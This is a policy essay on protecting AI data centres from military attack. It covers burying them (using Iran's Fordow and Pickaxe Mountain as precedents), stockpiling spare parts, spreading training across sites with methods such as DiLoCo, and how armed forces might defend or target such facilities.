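Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom, is the best-documented case of a state burying a strategic facility and a rival bombing it. Iran told inspectors that it had feared an attack on Natanz and wanted a second plant "so that the enrichment activities shall not be suspended", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and its electricity transformers and water chillers were in a separate building.

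On 25 September 2009, the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran had been covertly building an enrichment plant for several years (The White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). President Obama called its size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program" (Arms Control Association, *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*). Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only four days earlier. Iran said construction had begun in 2007, but satellite images showed work at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. The IAEA said the late declaration made it less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

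Fordow's secrecy, size and location on a military base alarmed other governments, as did its depth. Fordow therefore does not show how rivals would react to a bunker that a state announced in advance and let them inspect. Iran's stated reason also had some basis, since Israel and the United States eventually bombed both plants.

The mountain protected Fordow for some time. Israel could not reach the halls by itself, and Grossi said that the plant, unlike Natanz, had not lost power because it had its own emergency supply. An enrichment plant of that size needs far less electricity than a large AI site, so it is much easier to supply from within.

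On 22 June 2025 the United States hit Iran's underground nuclear site at Fordow with 12 GBU-57 bombs. According to Israel National News' *Last year's Bunker-Buster success may not be repeatable at Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later explained that the bombs had used existing openings, so they did not have to cut through 80 to 90 metres of rock. The attack took more than 15 years of study to prepare. A large underground data centre would need more and bigger openings than Fordow to release its heat, although its designers could learn from Iran's experience.

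The strikes did great damage. Five months later, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* described Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan as largely destroyed. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* says the attacks probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow. In October 2026, Grossi said the IAEA had seen no repair work at any of the bombed sites since June 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

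How far the strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme is still disputed. Estimates range from a few months, in a leaked American intelligence assessment, to years, according to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. Mahmoud Reza Aghamiri, an Iranian nuclear engineer who advises the country's atomic energy organisation, told Drop Site News that Iran had emptied Fordow two months before the war (*Iran Likely to Have Moved Nuclear Components Ahead of Fordow Attack*). He had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but inspectors cannot check his account because Iran had still not let them back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025 by mid-November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

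Even if Fordow never works again, Iran may have kept what it most needed, its highly enriched uranium. The European Council on Foreign Relations describes the stock as largely intact but trapped, mostly under Isfahan. Chips behind a collapsed tunnel would be in a similar position, except that they would lose value as better ones came out, while uranium is just as useful after a year underground. A blocked entrance would therefore hurt a data centre's owner more, and might be enough to satisfy an attacker.

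Iran has been building a larger complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, since 2020. Its halls are at least 100 metres underground, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than ever before. Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the complex, but satellite images can neither confirm nor refute this.

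By late November neither the United States nor Israel had bombed the underground halls at Pickaxe Mountain. In July, Ben-Yishai argued in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity and new stocks of American bunker-busting bombs. Depth may therefore have helped protect the site, but so may doubt about whether it was worth attacking. Even so, on 26 November President Trump named Pickaxe as the first target if strikes resumed, while acknowledging that the United States had seen no real activity there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026).

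Croucher argues that this doubt protects Iran better than the granite does, because an attacker can never be sure of success. Doubt could also prolong a conflict, since an attacker who cannot tell whether a bombing worked has a reason to bomb again. The same doubt would be hard to create about a large data centre, because anyone with a thermal camera could see whether it was still giving off a gigawatt of heat.

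### Partial protection and spare parts

Most owners will choose cheaper protection than building inside a mountain. The Russian guidelines list bunkers as the preferred option only for strategic sites, meaning those whose loss would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. Corporate data centres can stay in ordinary buildings above ground, according to Kommersant. Some Russian operators have already put up nets, and the new measures could raise their prices by up to 10 per cent, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*.

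The governor of Kemerovo, a mining region in Siberia, has proposed putting data centres in disused open-pit mines and quarries, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. The sides of a pit would block blast and low-flying drones, and the open top would let heat escape. That opening would also leave the data centre exposed to weapons diving from above, so it would still need a strong roof.

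Operators outside war zones have mostly prepared for intruders and car bombs by installing vehicle barriers, strong doors and blast-proof windows. John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority". Some of these measures would also stop fragments, but they protect the building better than the equipment outside it.

Any additional money for protection is probably best spent on transformers and chillers. Walls between transformers can stop a fire from spreading, and screens can protect chillers from fragments without blocking airflow. Both measures can force an attacker to use more weapons to cause the same outage, though neither will stop a direct missile hit.

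How long an outage lasts depends largely on spare parts. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, report "major cyber and physical security gaps" at AI sites and describe one attack, its details redacted, that could cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that they also found that many critical parts come mostly or entirely from China and that some have waiting lists of several years. They expect China to delay deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

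Outsiders cannot check the $20,000 figure, and security consultants benefit from alarming conclusions. But the general point about repairs fits Amazon's slow recovery in the UAE. The dependence on China is more worrying for the United States than for most countries, because its most likely attacker could also supply the replacement parts.

Stockpiling spare parts could be cheap by comparison. If servers and networking for a gigawatt cost $26 billion and last five years, each idle month wastes about $430 million. A stockpile that cut an outage from six months to one would save nearly $2.2 billion. Even if the owner put the chance of such an attack at only one in fifty, the stockpile would be worth about $43 million, before counting lost customers or the loss of a lead over rivals. The parts should be kept off site, since a spare transformer beside the original may burn with it.

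A tunnel would suit spare transformers and chillers well, because they produce no heat and need no power in storage. Burying the spares might do more to keep a gigawatt site running than burying the site itself, and would cost far less. It would not help much against an attacker who struck again after every repair, because the spares would eventually run out. Only active defence or other sites could then keep the work going.

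Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the necessary standard. His standard includes keeping Chinese spies out, which is more demanding than stopping drones. Owners can add nets and move spares at almost any site, but putting the cooling system behind thick walls is much easier before construction starts.

### What would settle the question

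The engineering dispute is about scale, so the most useful evidence would be a working underground AI site of at least 100 megawatts. Its owner could switch off part of the surface cooling and the grid supply and measure how long the chips kept running. A smaller test could show whether liquid-cooled racks and their pipes survive the shock that a nearby explosion sends through rock.

A reliable estimate of the cost of hardening a large AI site would require someone who neither sells bunkers nor advocates a particular doctrine to price a specific design, including power and cooling. The UAE may have to price such a design if it puts part of its AI campus underground. Its figures would be more informative than any estimate so far, though a government that has promised investors security might not publish them.

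Inspectors at Fordow could establish whether the halls collapsed and how many centrifuges survived. Their findings would show how much protection 80 to 90 metres of rock gave against an attacker who knew the site well. They would not show how well a large AI data centre would survive, because it would have to get rid of a gigawatt of heat, which Fordow never had to do.

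## How far AI computing can be spread over many sites

Dispersal makes heat easier to manage, because a 100-megawatt site has only a tenth as much to release as a gigawatt site. It also gives an attacker more targets, but how much this protects the system depends on what the sites are used for. A bank needs only one surviving copy of its records, while an inference service loses capacity with every site destroyed. A frontier training run, which builds a model meant to be among the most capable in the world, may stop if its sites cannot exchange results.

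### Stored data and ordinary services

Strategic depth traditionally means territory that a country can give up while it recovers, as the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. *Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) proposes the concept of "digital strategic depth", meaning a state's ability to keep its military, government and economy competitive despite disruption to its digital infrastructure. Blake Herzinger is Microsoft's defence and national security policy lead for Asia and acknowledges a direct commercial interest in persuading governments to use large commercial clouds.

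He recommends dispersion, elasticity and optionality. Dispersion means keeping data and computing in several places and legal jurisdictions. Elasticity means being able to move work away from a damaged site and expand it elsewhere. Optionality means being free to change suppliers. A government with copies in ten countries would still lack optionality if one company ran all ten sites.

Data is the easiest thing to protect by dispersal, because a copy costs little and is as good as the original. Ukraine put data and essential military applications on cloud servers abroad, where Russia could not bomb them without attacking another country. South Korea kept too much in one place, and fires at data centres there in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services.

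The copies have to be far enough apart, as Amazon's customers found when Iran disabled several zones at once. The Pentagon's planned Unified Cloud Marketplace, through which it would buy cloud services, requires each provider to have data centres at least 400 miles (640 km) apart on separate power grids. The UAE, Israel and Taiwan are all too small to have two sites that far apart, so countries of their size that want this much distance have to keep a copy abroad.

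Many governments would rather keep all their data at home, and some have laws that require it. A foreign government may demand access to data stored on its territory, or may stop being friendly. Herzinger concedes that a foreign company may also interrupt a service for legal or political reasons, sometimes because of an ally's decision. He replies that a government can encrypt its data, control who has access and spread its work among several companies.

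Encryption stops a host from reading stored files, but it does not help a government that has lost access to them. Servers also normally have to decrypt data before working on it. Keeping one copy at home and another abroad would guard against both bombing and a broken partnership.

American AI companies take similar risks when they build abroad. Brookings warns that spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and that the host country's laws could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The host could also gain leverage because moving a data centre is expensive. If enough American AI computing ended up in one foreign region, the United States might feel obliged to defend it and could be drawn into conflicts as a result.

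In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) nevertheless want democracies to build more AI computing together, partly for resilience. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in 2025. The paper's financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre suggests that companies have only a modest commercial reason to avoid a war zone. Without a war, the UAE is the most profitable of the ten countries in the model, because data centres there start operating soonest. A long war would drop it to sixth, but its returns would be only 7.8 per cent below those in the United States.

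That may be too optimistic. In the long-war case, insurance costs 1 per cent of capital costs a year, but according to one estimate cited in the paper, war cover in the Gulf rose to 5 per cent of the insured sum after the fighting began.

### Inference

An inference site can work alone if it has a full copy of the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers) takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits in the memory of one modern rack. Distance adds little to the time a chatbot takes to answer, so the operator can send a request to almost any site with free chips.

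Dispersal also makes spare capacity cheaper. To keep a gigawatt in service after losing a site, an operator with two sites needs a gigawatt at each. An operator with 100-megawatt sites needs only eleven, or 1.1 gigawatts in total. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the spare capacity costs $3.8 billion instead of $38 billion, although it covers the loss of only one small site.

Smaller sites may also open sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre about $550 million, so opening a year earlier could pay for a good deal of duplication across sites.

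Dispersal makes a model harder to destroy, but its main drawback is that the model becomes easier to steal. Every inference site holds a complete copy of the model, so an operator with eleven sites has to protect all eleven from theft.

### Why training is harder to split

All the chips in a training run update the same model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains the usual method, data parallelism, in which several copies of the model learn from different parts of the data. After each step, the chips combine what the copies have learned, so that every copy starts the next step with the same parameters. One slow part therefore delays the whole job, as Microsoft's Azure technology chief, Mark Russinovich, points out in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

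Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each. A full set of changes to those parameters is 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a one-terabit-per-second link. If the chips need five seconds to process each batch of data and cannot continue during the transfer, they are idle about three-quarters of the time.

The owner can buy faster links. Epoch AI worked out how a company might use 23 sites in the eastern United States to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 10 gigawatts of power. About 4,800 km of fibre would join the sites in a ring, with each connection carrying 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Sending the changes would take about 0.2 seconds, and signals would need another 0.024 seconds to travel the whole network. If each batch took about five seconds, training would slow by at most 5 per cent. The network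 would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

Nobody has tried spreading AI computing over several sites at a scale of 10 gigawatts, but NVIDIA reports a smaller test from 2025. The company trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites together ran at over 96 per cent of the speed of the same number of GPUs in Chicago alone.

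*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) is less encouraging. Its simulations suggest that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips idle for significantly longer. The two results are compatible because the effect depends on how long the chips can compute before they need data from the other site. The 21-millisecond round trip that NVIDIA measured hardly matters if a step takes five seconds, but matters a great deal if it takes a tenth of a second.

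When every site has to finish each step of a training run, a failure at one site interrupts the work at all of them, however fast the links are. If each of Epoch AI's 23 sites had a 1 per cent chance of being knocked out in a given month, the run would have about a 21 per cent chance of being interrupted at least once that month. The other sites could restart from a saved copy of the model, so the owner would usually lose time rather than the whole run.

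### Exchanging results less often

The alternative to faster links is to let the sites work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the same model for many steps, then sends the others the total change in its parameters. The system averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and returns the result to every site.

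Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the inventors could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of performance. In the trillion-parameter example, 500 steps take about 42 minutes, and average traffic falls 500-fold, to about 6.4 gigabits per second. Each exchange still takes 16 seconds on the one-terabit link, but that adds less than 1 per cent to the training time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times, which lowers peak traffic on the link.

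The saving makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart while they train separately. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. An owner would then need 1.5 gigawatts over eight sites to match one gigawatt at a single site, at an extra cost of $19 billion.

Google DeepMind's newer results look better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) changed the method so that the groups of chips, called learners, no longer wait for each other. A central synchroniser combines the changes from whichever learners are ready. If one fails, the others continue, and it can catch up when it returns. With eight learners, models of up to nine billion parameters scored about as well on standard tests as models trained in the usual way.

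They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that a chip failed more than once a minute. With the new method, 88 per cent of the available computing time went to useful training, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and carry on. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips. Random breakdowns are also a mild test of what a bombing would do, because most failed chips soon return to service and a destroyed data centre would not.

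*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a shorter account for Google DeepMind, describes two tests that the method passed, both closer to the conditions of an attack. In one, training continued after the researchers removed whole learners. In the other, they trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Ordinary connections between data centres can reach those speeds, so an owner would not need to build anything like the 6,000-terabit network.

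In another experiment, Douillard and colleagues began with four learners and added up to twelve more when spare capacity became available, which cut the training time by 38 per cent without making the model noticeably worse. A company that lost a training site to an attack could in principle replace some of its capacity with chips from its inference sites, even if they were of a different generation, but its customers would get slower service.

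The weakest results for multi-site training come from public supercomputers. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) on machines in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. The three-site model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained at a single site on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A two-site version scored 37.5 and took nearly 20 hours to train, compared with under six for the single site.

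Palanciyan and colleagues call the method "operational rather than competitive". Sites dropped out four times during a run of nearly 24 hours, but the system kept operating and reassigned the unfinished data, which was 1.2 per cent of what it had handed out. At the end, only the Dutch machine was still training.

The gap in quality between this project and Google's may be partly due to model size, since Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. The two teams also used different versions of DiLoCo and different tests. Neither trained a model nearly as large as NVIDIA's.

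### Who already trains across several sites

Google and OpenAI already spread some large training runs over several computing clusters. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, collects evidence that Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites and that OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, though clusters can share a site. Separate sites can also be close together. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* describes a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles from each other and another about 50 miles away. The Pentagon's rule would count them all as one location.

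Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are much further apart, roughly 1,000 km. Microsoft has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre to connect them and later sites, and says the network will cut some training jobs from several months to weeks. It has not published how much efficiency is lost over that distance. Microsoft spread the computing out because no one place had enough land and power, so it had no need to choose sites that would survive a war.

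Commercial pressure will therefore disperse training only to a limited extent. Epoch AI expects companies to build the biggest single sites they can and to connect several only when one place cannot supply enough power, because extra links add points of failure, permits and engineering work. A 10-gigawatt system might then consist of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts, each of which would be among the most valuable targets in the country.

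Some projects spread training much more widely. In March 2026, Templar trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, using hardware from more than 70 contributors, according to Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026). The model performed nearly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Such a network would be very hard to bomb and hard for governments to inspect.

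It would also be a poor substitute for a frontier data centre. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for the leading models. The computing used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

Governments have also begun to train models across sites. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built a prototype model together by exchanging weights, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. They did this to avoid sharing sensitive data, but a military could use the same arrangement to survive an attack.

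### Inference for AI research

Training now includes a lot of work that resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The sites that generate attempts can work from a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they do not have to synchronise with the trainer after every update. Microsoft built its network to move such jobs between sites.

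In INTELLECT-2, a project by the start-up Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines generated the attempts used to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that generating them took four times as much computing as updating the model. If a frontier developer had the same ratio and divided the generating equally among ten remote sites, losing one would remove 8 per cent of the project's computing. Losing the site that updates the model would be much more serious, although that site would hold only a fifth of the computing and would be easier to duplicate.

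AI agents that write code, read papers or run small experiments can also work at separate sites. AI research by AI systems, the work that MAIM's proponents most want states to be able to interrupt, may therefore be some of the easiest frontier work to disperse. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large training runs, so an attacker could still slow the research by destroying the few sites capable of such runs.

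How far this shift will go is uncertain. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, but it also cites a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear, because rising demand for AI might encourage companies to train larger models. Even if training's share of energy use fell, the largest training runs could keep growing.

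### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. An owner with one large site then has an 80 per cent chance of losing everything. Splitting the same capacity equally among ten sites reduces that chance to about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰), because all ten would have to be destroyed. The expected surviving capacity is 20 per cent either way, because each site still has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving.

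If every site holds a full copy of the stored data, dispersal raises the chance of keeping that data from 20 to 89 per cent. The benefit for inference is smaller. The operator will probably keep some capacity running, which may be enough for the army or the hospitals, but most customers will lose their service.

Dispersal can make a training run less likely to survive an attack. If each site has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, a run on a single site has the same chance. A run spread equally over ten sites that needs at least half of its computing to finish in a useful time needs five or more sites to survive, and the chance of that is only about 3 per cent. A run that can continue on any two sites has a 62 per cent chance, though with only two left it would take five times as long as with all ten. In a war, methods that tolerate the loss of most sites would therefore matter much more than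 a few percentage points of efficiency.

Spreading computing over more sites reduces average losses only if the attacker lacks the weapons, crews, targeting information or time to attack them all. An attacker that can make five attacks, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying a site, will on average destroy four sites out of ten, leaving 60 per cent of the computing. With 20 sites, 80 per cent will be left on average. If all the computing were at a single large site, the same five attacks would almost certainly destroy it.

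Whether an attacker would run short of weapons depends on which ones it uses. The United States has few bombs that can reach a deep bunker, but a country that mass-produces drones can easily send one to each of 20 surface sites. Dispersal also spreads the defences more thinly. An owner with enough interceptors to protect one site well may have too few to protect ten to the same standard, which would raise the chance of losing each one. Dispersal therefore works best when the sites are hard to find or reach, or when each extra target would use up weapons that the attacker has few of.

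### Failures that sites share

The 11 per cent figure depends on the sites failing independently, but real sites have a lot in common. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one event disables all ten, the chance of total loss rises to about 20 per cent. Building more sites would not bring it below 10 per cent.

Data centres that share a power grid can fail together. *Multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper that describes large jobs occupying most of one data centre, or several on the same grid. Epoch AI chose its 23 sites because they were near gas-fired power stations with spare capacity, which makes commercial sense but would leave many of them dependent on the same pipelines. Separate grids, which the Pentagon requires, and generators with fuel on site reduce this danger.

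Long fibre links are another weakness. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes networks between data centres as less resilient than networks inside them, with more lost data and less certain physical links. After one cut in a ring like Epoch AI's, traffic could go the other way round at a lower speed. Two cuts would split the ring in two. A saboteur could make both cuts with a digger, without going near a data centre. Training with DiLoCo would be less disrupted, because each part could continue for a while and combine its results with the other part's later.

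Software may be the hardest thing to separate. The same malicious code can disable ten sites that run the same cooling controls, and sites that train a model together must accept each other's changes, so a corrupted update could reach every copy. Google's method also depends on its synchroniser, and Palanciyan and colleagues ran their coordinating software on one virtual machine. Both are easier to protect than a hall of GPUs. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors and needs far less memory than a learner, so the owner could keep a spare in another region. Older copies of the model, stored offline, would help the owner recover from a corrupted update.

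### Testing dispersed training at full scale

The published experiments do not show how well a large model trains across sites that don't keep in step. NVIDIA's large model needed its two sites to keep in step, and Google's models, which did not need this, were much smaller. A developer could test this by training the same frontier-sized model twice with the same data and computing power, once at a single site and once over eight sites on separate grids. If the dispersed model were equally good, Epoch AI's estimate that eight sites waste a third of the computing would be too pessimistic for large models. If it were clearly worse, companies would still disperse training only when they ran out of power or feared an attack.

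The developer would also have to test the system by switching sites off without warning and leaving them off. Losing five of eight sites, along with the synchroniser and one of the main fibre routes, would be closer to what a determined enemy might do than losing just one, which would be a fairly easy test. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a report from a supercomputing conference in November 2026, warns that fast links do not necessarily make two large clusters behave like one. For an owner who fears attack, it is at least as important that each cluster can carry on without the other.

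## Data centres in defensive and offensive military doctrine

Companies can bury or disperse their data centres, but only governments can defend them with missile batteries or order an attack on another country's. Armed forces have long had doctrine (agreed principles for how to fight) on protecting air bases and bombing arms factories, but they have far less on data centres. Russia has issued guidelines, the UAE is reviewing its AI campus, and Iran has listed technology companies as targets. In the United States, which has most of the world's advanced AI computing, most of the ideas on the subject still come from analysts.

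Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, call data centres "key terrain", the American military term for a place that gives a marked advantage to whichever side holds it, such as a hill above a road. Both teach at the US Naval War College but write in their own names, so the label is a proposal and not official policy.

Most analysts expect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to focus on major ports and the area around Taipei, in the north. Vogt and Kollars suggest that new data centres in the south could give China another objective, to seize AI infrastructure intact. Their other example is Johor in Malaysia, where American and Chinese companies have both built data centres. In a regional war, Beijing might press the Malaysian government to shut the Americans out, rather than seize the sites by force.

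### Passive defence in a major war

RAND's *Passive Defenses in Major War* (2025), a summary of the report *Passive Aggressive*, identifies two purposes for passive defences. Before a war, they help convince an enemy that its preferred method of attack is too risky and unlikely to succeed. During a war, they disrupt the enemy's kill chain (the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result) and reduce the damage from precision weapons.

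RAND was writing about military forces, which are easier to protect than a data centre at most of these steps. Aircraft can move before an enemy finds them, but a large data centre stays in one place and gives off heat. Its owner can still hide which site is doing the important work by moving jobs between sites and keeping tenants' names secret. Nets and walls make the site harder to damage. After an attack, the owner can keep quiet about the results, as Yandex and Sberbank did about their AI hardware, so that the attacker does not know whether to strike again.

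Walton and Shugart's *Concrete Sky*, a Hudson Institute study of American air bases, also counts deception and tactical dispersal as passive defences. In tactical dispersal, aircraft move to other airfields when an attack seems likely. A data centre can move its computing jobs to other sites in the same way, but its chips stay where they are. Deception is also harder for data centres than for aircraft. A dummy aircraft can be little more than a painted shape, but a convincing dummy of a gigawatt data centre would need power lines and cooling equipment, and would have to give off a great deal of heat.

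Walton and Shugart cite RAND analysts who found robust passive defences the most cost-effective way to make air bases more resilient. That finding may not apply to AI data centres, because an aircraft can sit in a closed concrete shelter until its crew needs it, but chips have to release heat whenever they are running.

### Air defence and its competing priorities

Active defence can protect a site without blocking its airflow, but it uses up munitions. Suppose 50 drones attack a data centre and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of bringing one down. If the defenders fire one interceptor at each drone, about ten drones will get through. Firing two at each drone lets only about two through, but uses 100 interceptors in one raid. Two drones could still set a transformer on fire, so the outdoor equipment needs screens as well.

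Data centres would also have to compete for air defences with ports, cities and military bases. The US Air Force has been slow to protect even its own airfields. According to RAND, between 2019 and 2024 it received an average of $1.2 billion a year for active defence of its bases and $0.8 billion for passive defence. Construction funding for new bases or hardening in the Pacific averaged only $0.3 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing. RAND found that passive defence had no strong advocates within the service, and private data centres would probably have even less support.

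Distance gives American and Chinese sites some protection. Vogt and Kollars think that being inside a large country shields a data centre from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Distance helps less against drones launched from nearby. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them against air bases. Guarding against such attacks requires cheap, short-range defences at many sites, and a few expensive missile batteries would do little good.

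A government could save money by putting data centres on military bases, where the same air-defence batteries could protect both. However, the data centres would then be close to targets an enemy already wanted to hit. Stargate UAE has this problem because it is near an air base.

### Who pays and who commands

American policy on private data centres is mostly about building them. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan declared their construction a national security imperative and called for high-security standards for data centres that do military and intelligence work. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that the government had not produced those standards by June 2026.

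The American government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead agency that can set minimum security requirements. AI data centres are not a separate sector, so different sites fall under different agencies, and no agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on a data centre. If saboteurs damaged a site's water supply and its substation, the Environmental Protection Agency would be the lead agency for the water supply and the Department of Energy for the substation.

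The American Security Project wants to make AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with minimum standards and a permanent body to coordinate with the water, energy and communications agencies. It also suggests that Congress could extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI projects. That law lets the president put national defence orders ahead of others, so extending it might help an operator get a replacement transformer that would otherwise take years to arrive.

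Critical-infrastructure status would settle who sets the rules for data centres and whom their operators should contact, but it would not provide missile interceptors. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside $500 billion for computing. The US Air Force alone received about $2 billion a year to defend its bases, yet RAND found only limited improvement in their resilience. The project's figure looks reasonable for fences, guards and better software, but that sum would not buy much protection from missiles.

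Responsibility is even less clear abroad. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the American government owes to a privately owned, American-linked data centre in another country. It warns that if such sites become regular targets, host governments may prefer Chinese suppliers. A promise to defend the sites could prevent this, but it would also commit American forces to protecting locations that companies chose for commercial reasons, such as cheap electricity.

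Rough, a cloud systems engineer, points out that American doctrine has no complete model for fighting with infrastructure that belongs to profit-making companies, although the Pentagon already buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. He proposes a "digital terrain doctrine", which the armed forces, civilian agencies and companies would develop together. It would require computing workloads to switch automatically between commercial and government sites, set thresholds for answering an attack with force, and include procedures for nationalising computing in an emergency.

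The nationalisation procedures address the risk that a company will stop serving an army. In autumn 2025, for example, Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that was reportedly using its cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. But the prospect of emergency seizure might make companies more reluctant to reserve spare capacity or to build in a country that has them. Rough's doctrine remains a proposal. The closest measure Congress has adopted requires the Pentagon to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on its data systems and the infrastructure behind them.

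### Attacking armies and societies

An attacker might want to weaken forces that depend on a data centre, put pressure on a society, or stop a rival's AI programme, and each aim calls for different targets.

Destroying data infrastructure could weaken several weapons at once, because computing now links them together. David Deptula, a retired American air force general, argues that this infrastructure will connect long-range munitions, aircraft, missile defences and drones, according to Fortune (2026). Armies have reason to place computing near the fighting when delay matters, but this puts it within easier reach of the enemy. Attacking the site that trained a model would usually do little to weaken these weapons, because copies of the finished model will already be running elsewhere.

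There is no good evidence yet that such an attack works. Iran said it struck the Amazon sites because they might be supporting enemy operations. In March 2026, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, found no public information on whether any armed forces had used the sites or whether the strikes had affected military operations. The Intercept (2026) reached the same conclusion that month. TechRadar wrote in September that the strikes had knocked American military capabilities offline, but did not say which.

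An attacker trying to coerce a society would choose ordinary cloud sites shared by many banks, shops and public services, because one strike affects them all. *Clouds of war*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that attacks on data centres can widen a conflict, and a shared cloud makes that more likely because its customers may live in countries that are not at war. Losing such services does not necessarily make a government give in. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both kept fighting and attacking each other's data centres.

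An attacker that wants to stop an AI programme has to hit training sites hard enough to delay the work for months or years, and it may have to act before a war has started. Rough asks whether a pre-emptive cyber strike on a Chinese data centre that trains military AI would be an act of war, a necessary deterrent or a proportionate response. He does not answer, but he wants Congress to authorise some kinds of strike in advance so that commanders can act quickly in a crisis. Advance approval would also leave less time to discover that the intelligence was wrong, and a model in training rarely poses a threat of attack within hours.

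### The CNAS study and the Chinese reaction

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 study for CNAS is the most detailed recent discussion of whether Washington should stop a Chinese AGI programme. Stokes assumes AGI is imminent or already exists and does not predict when it will arrive. He divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe the moment AGI emerges. A government using his scheme might therefore not know which phase it was in when it had to decide.

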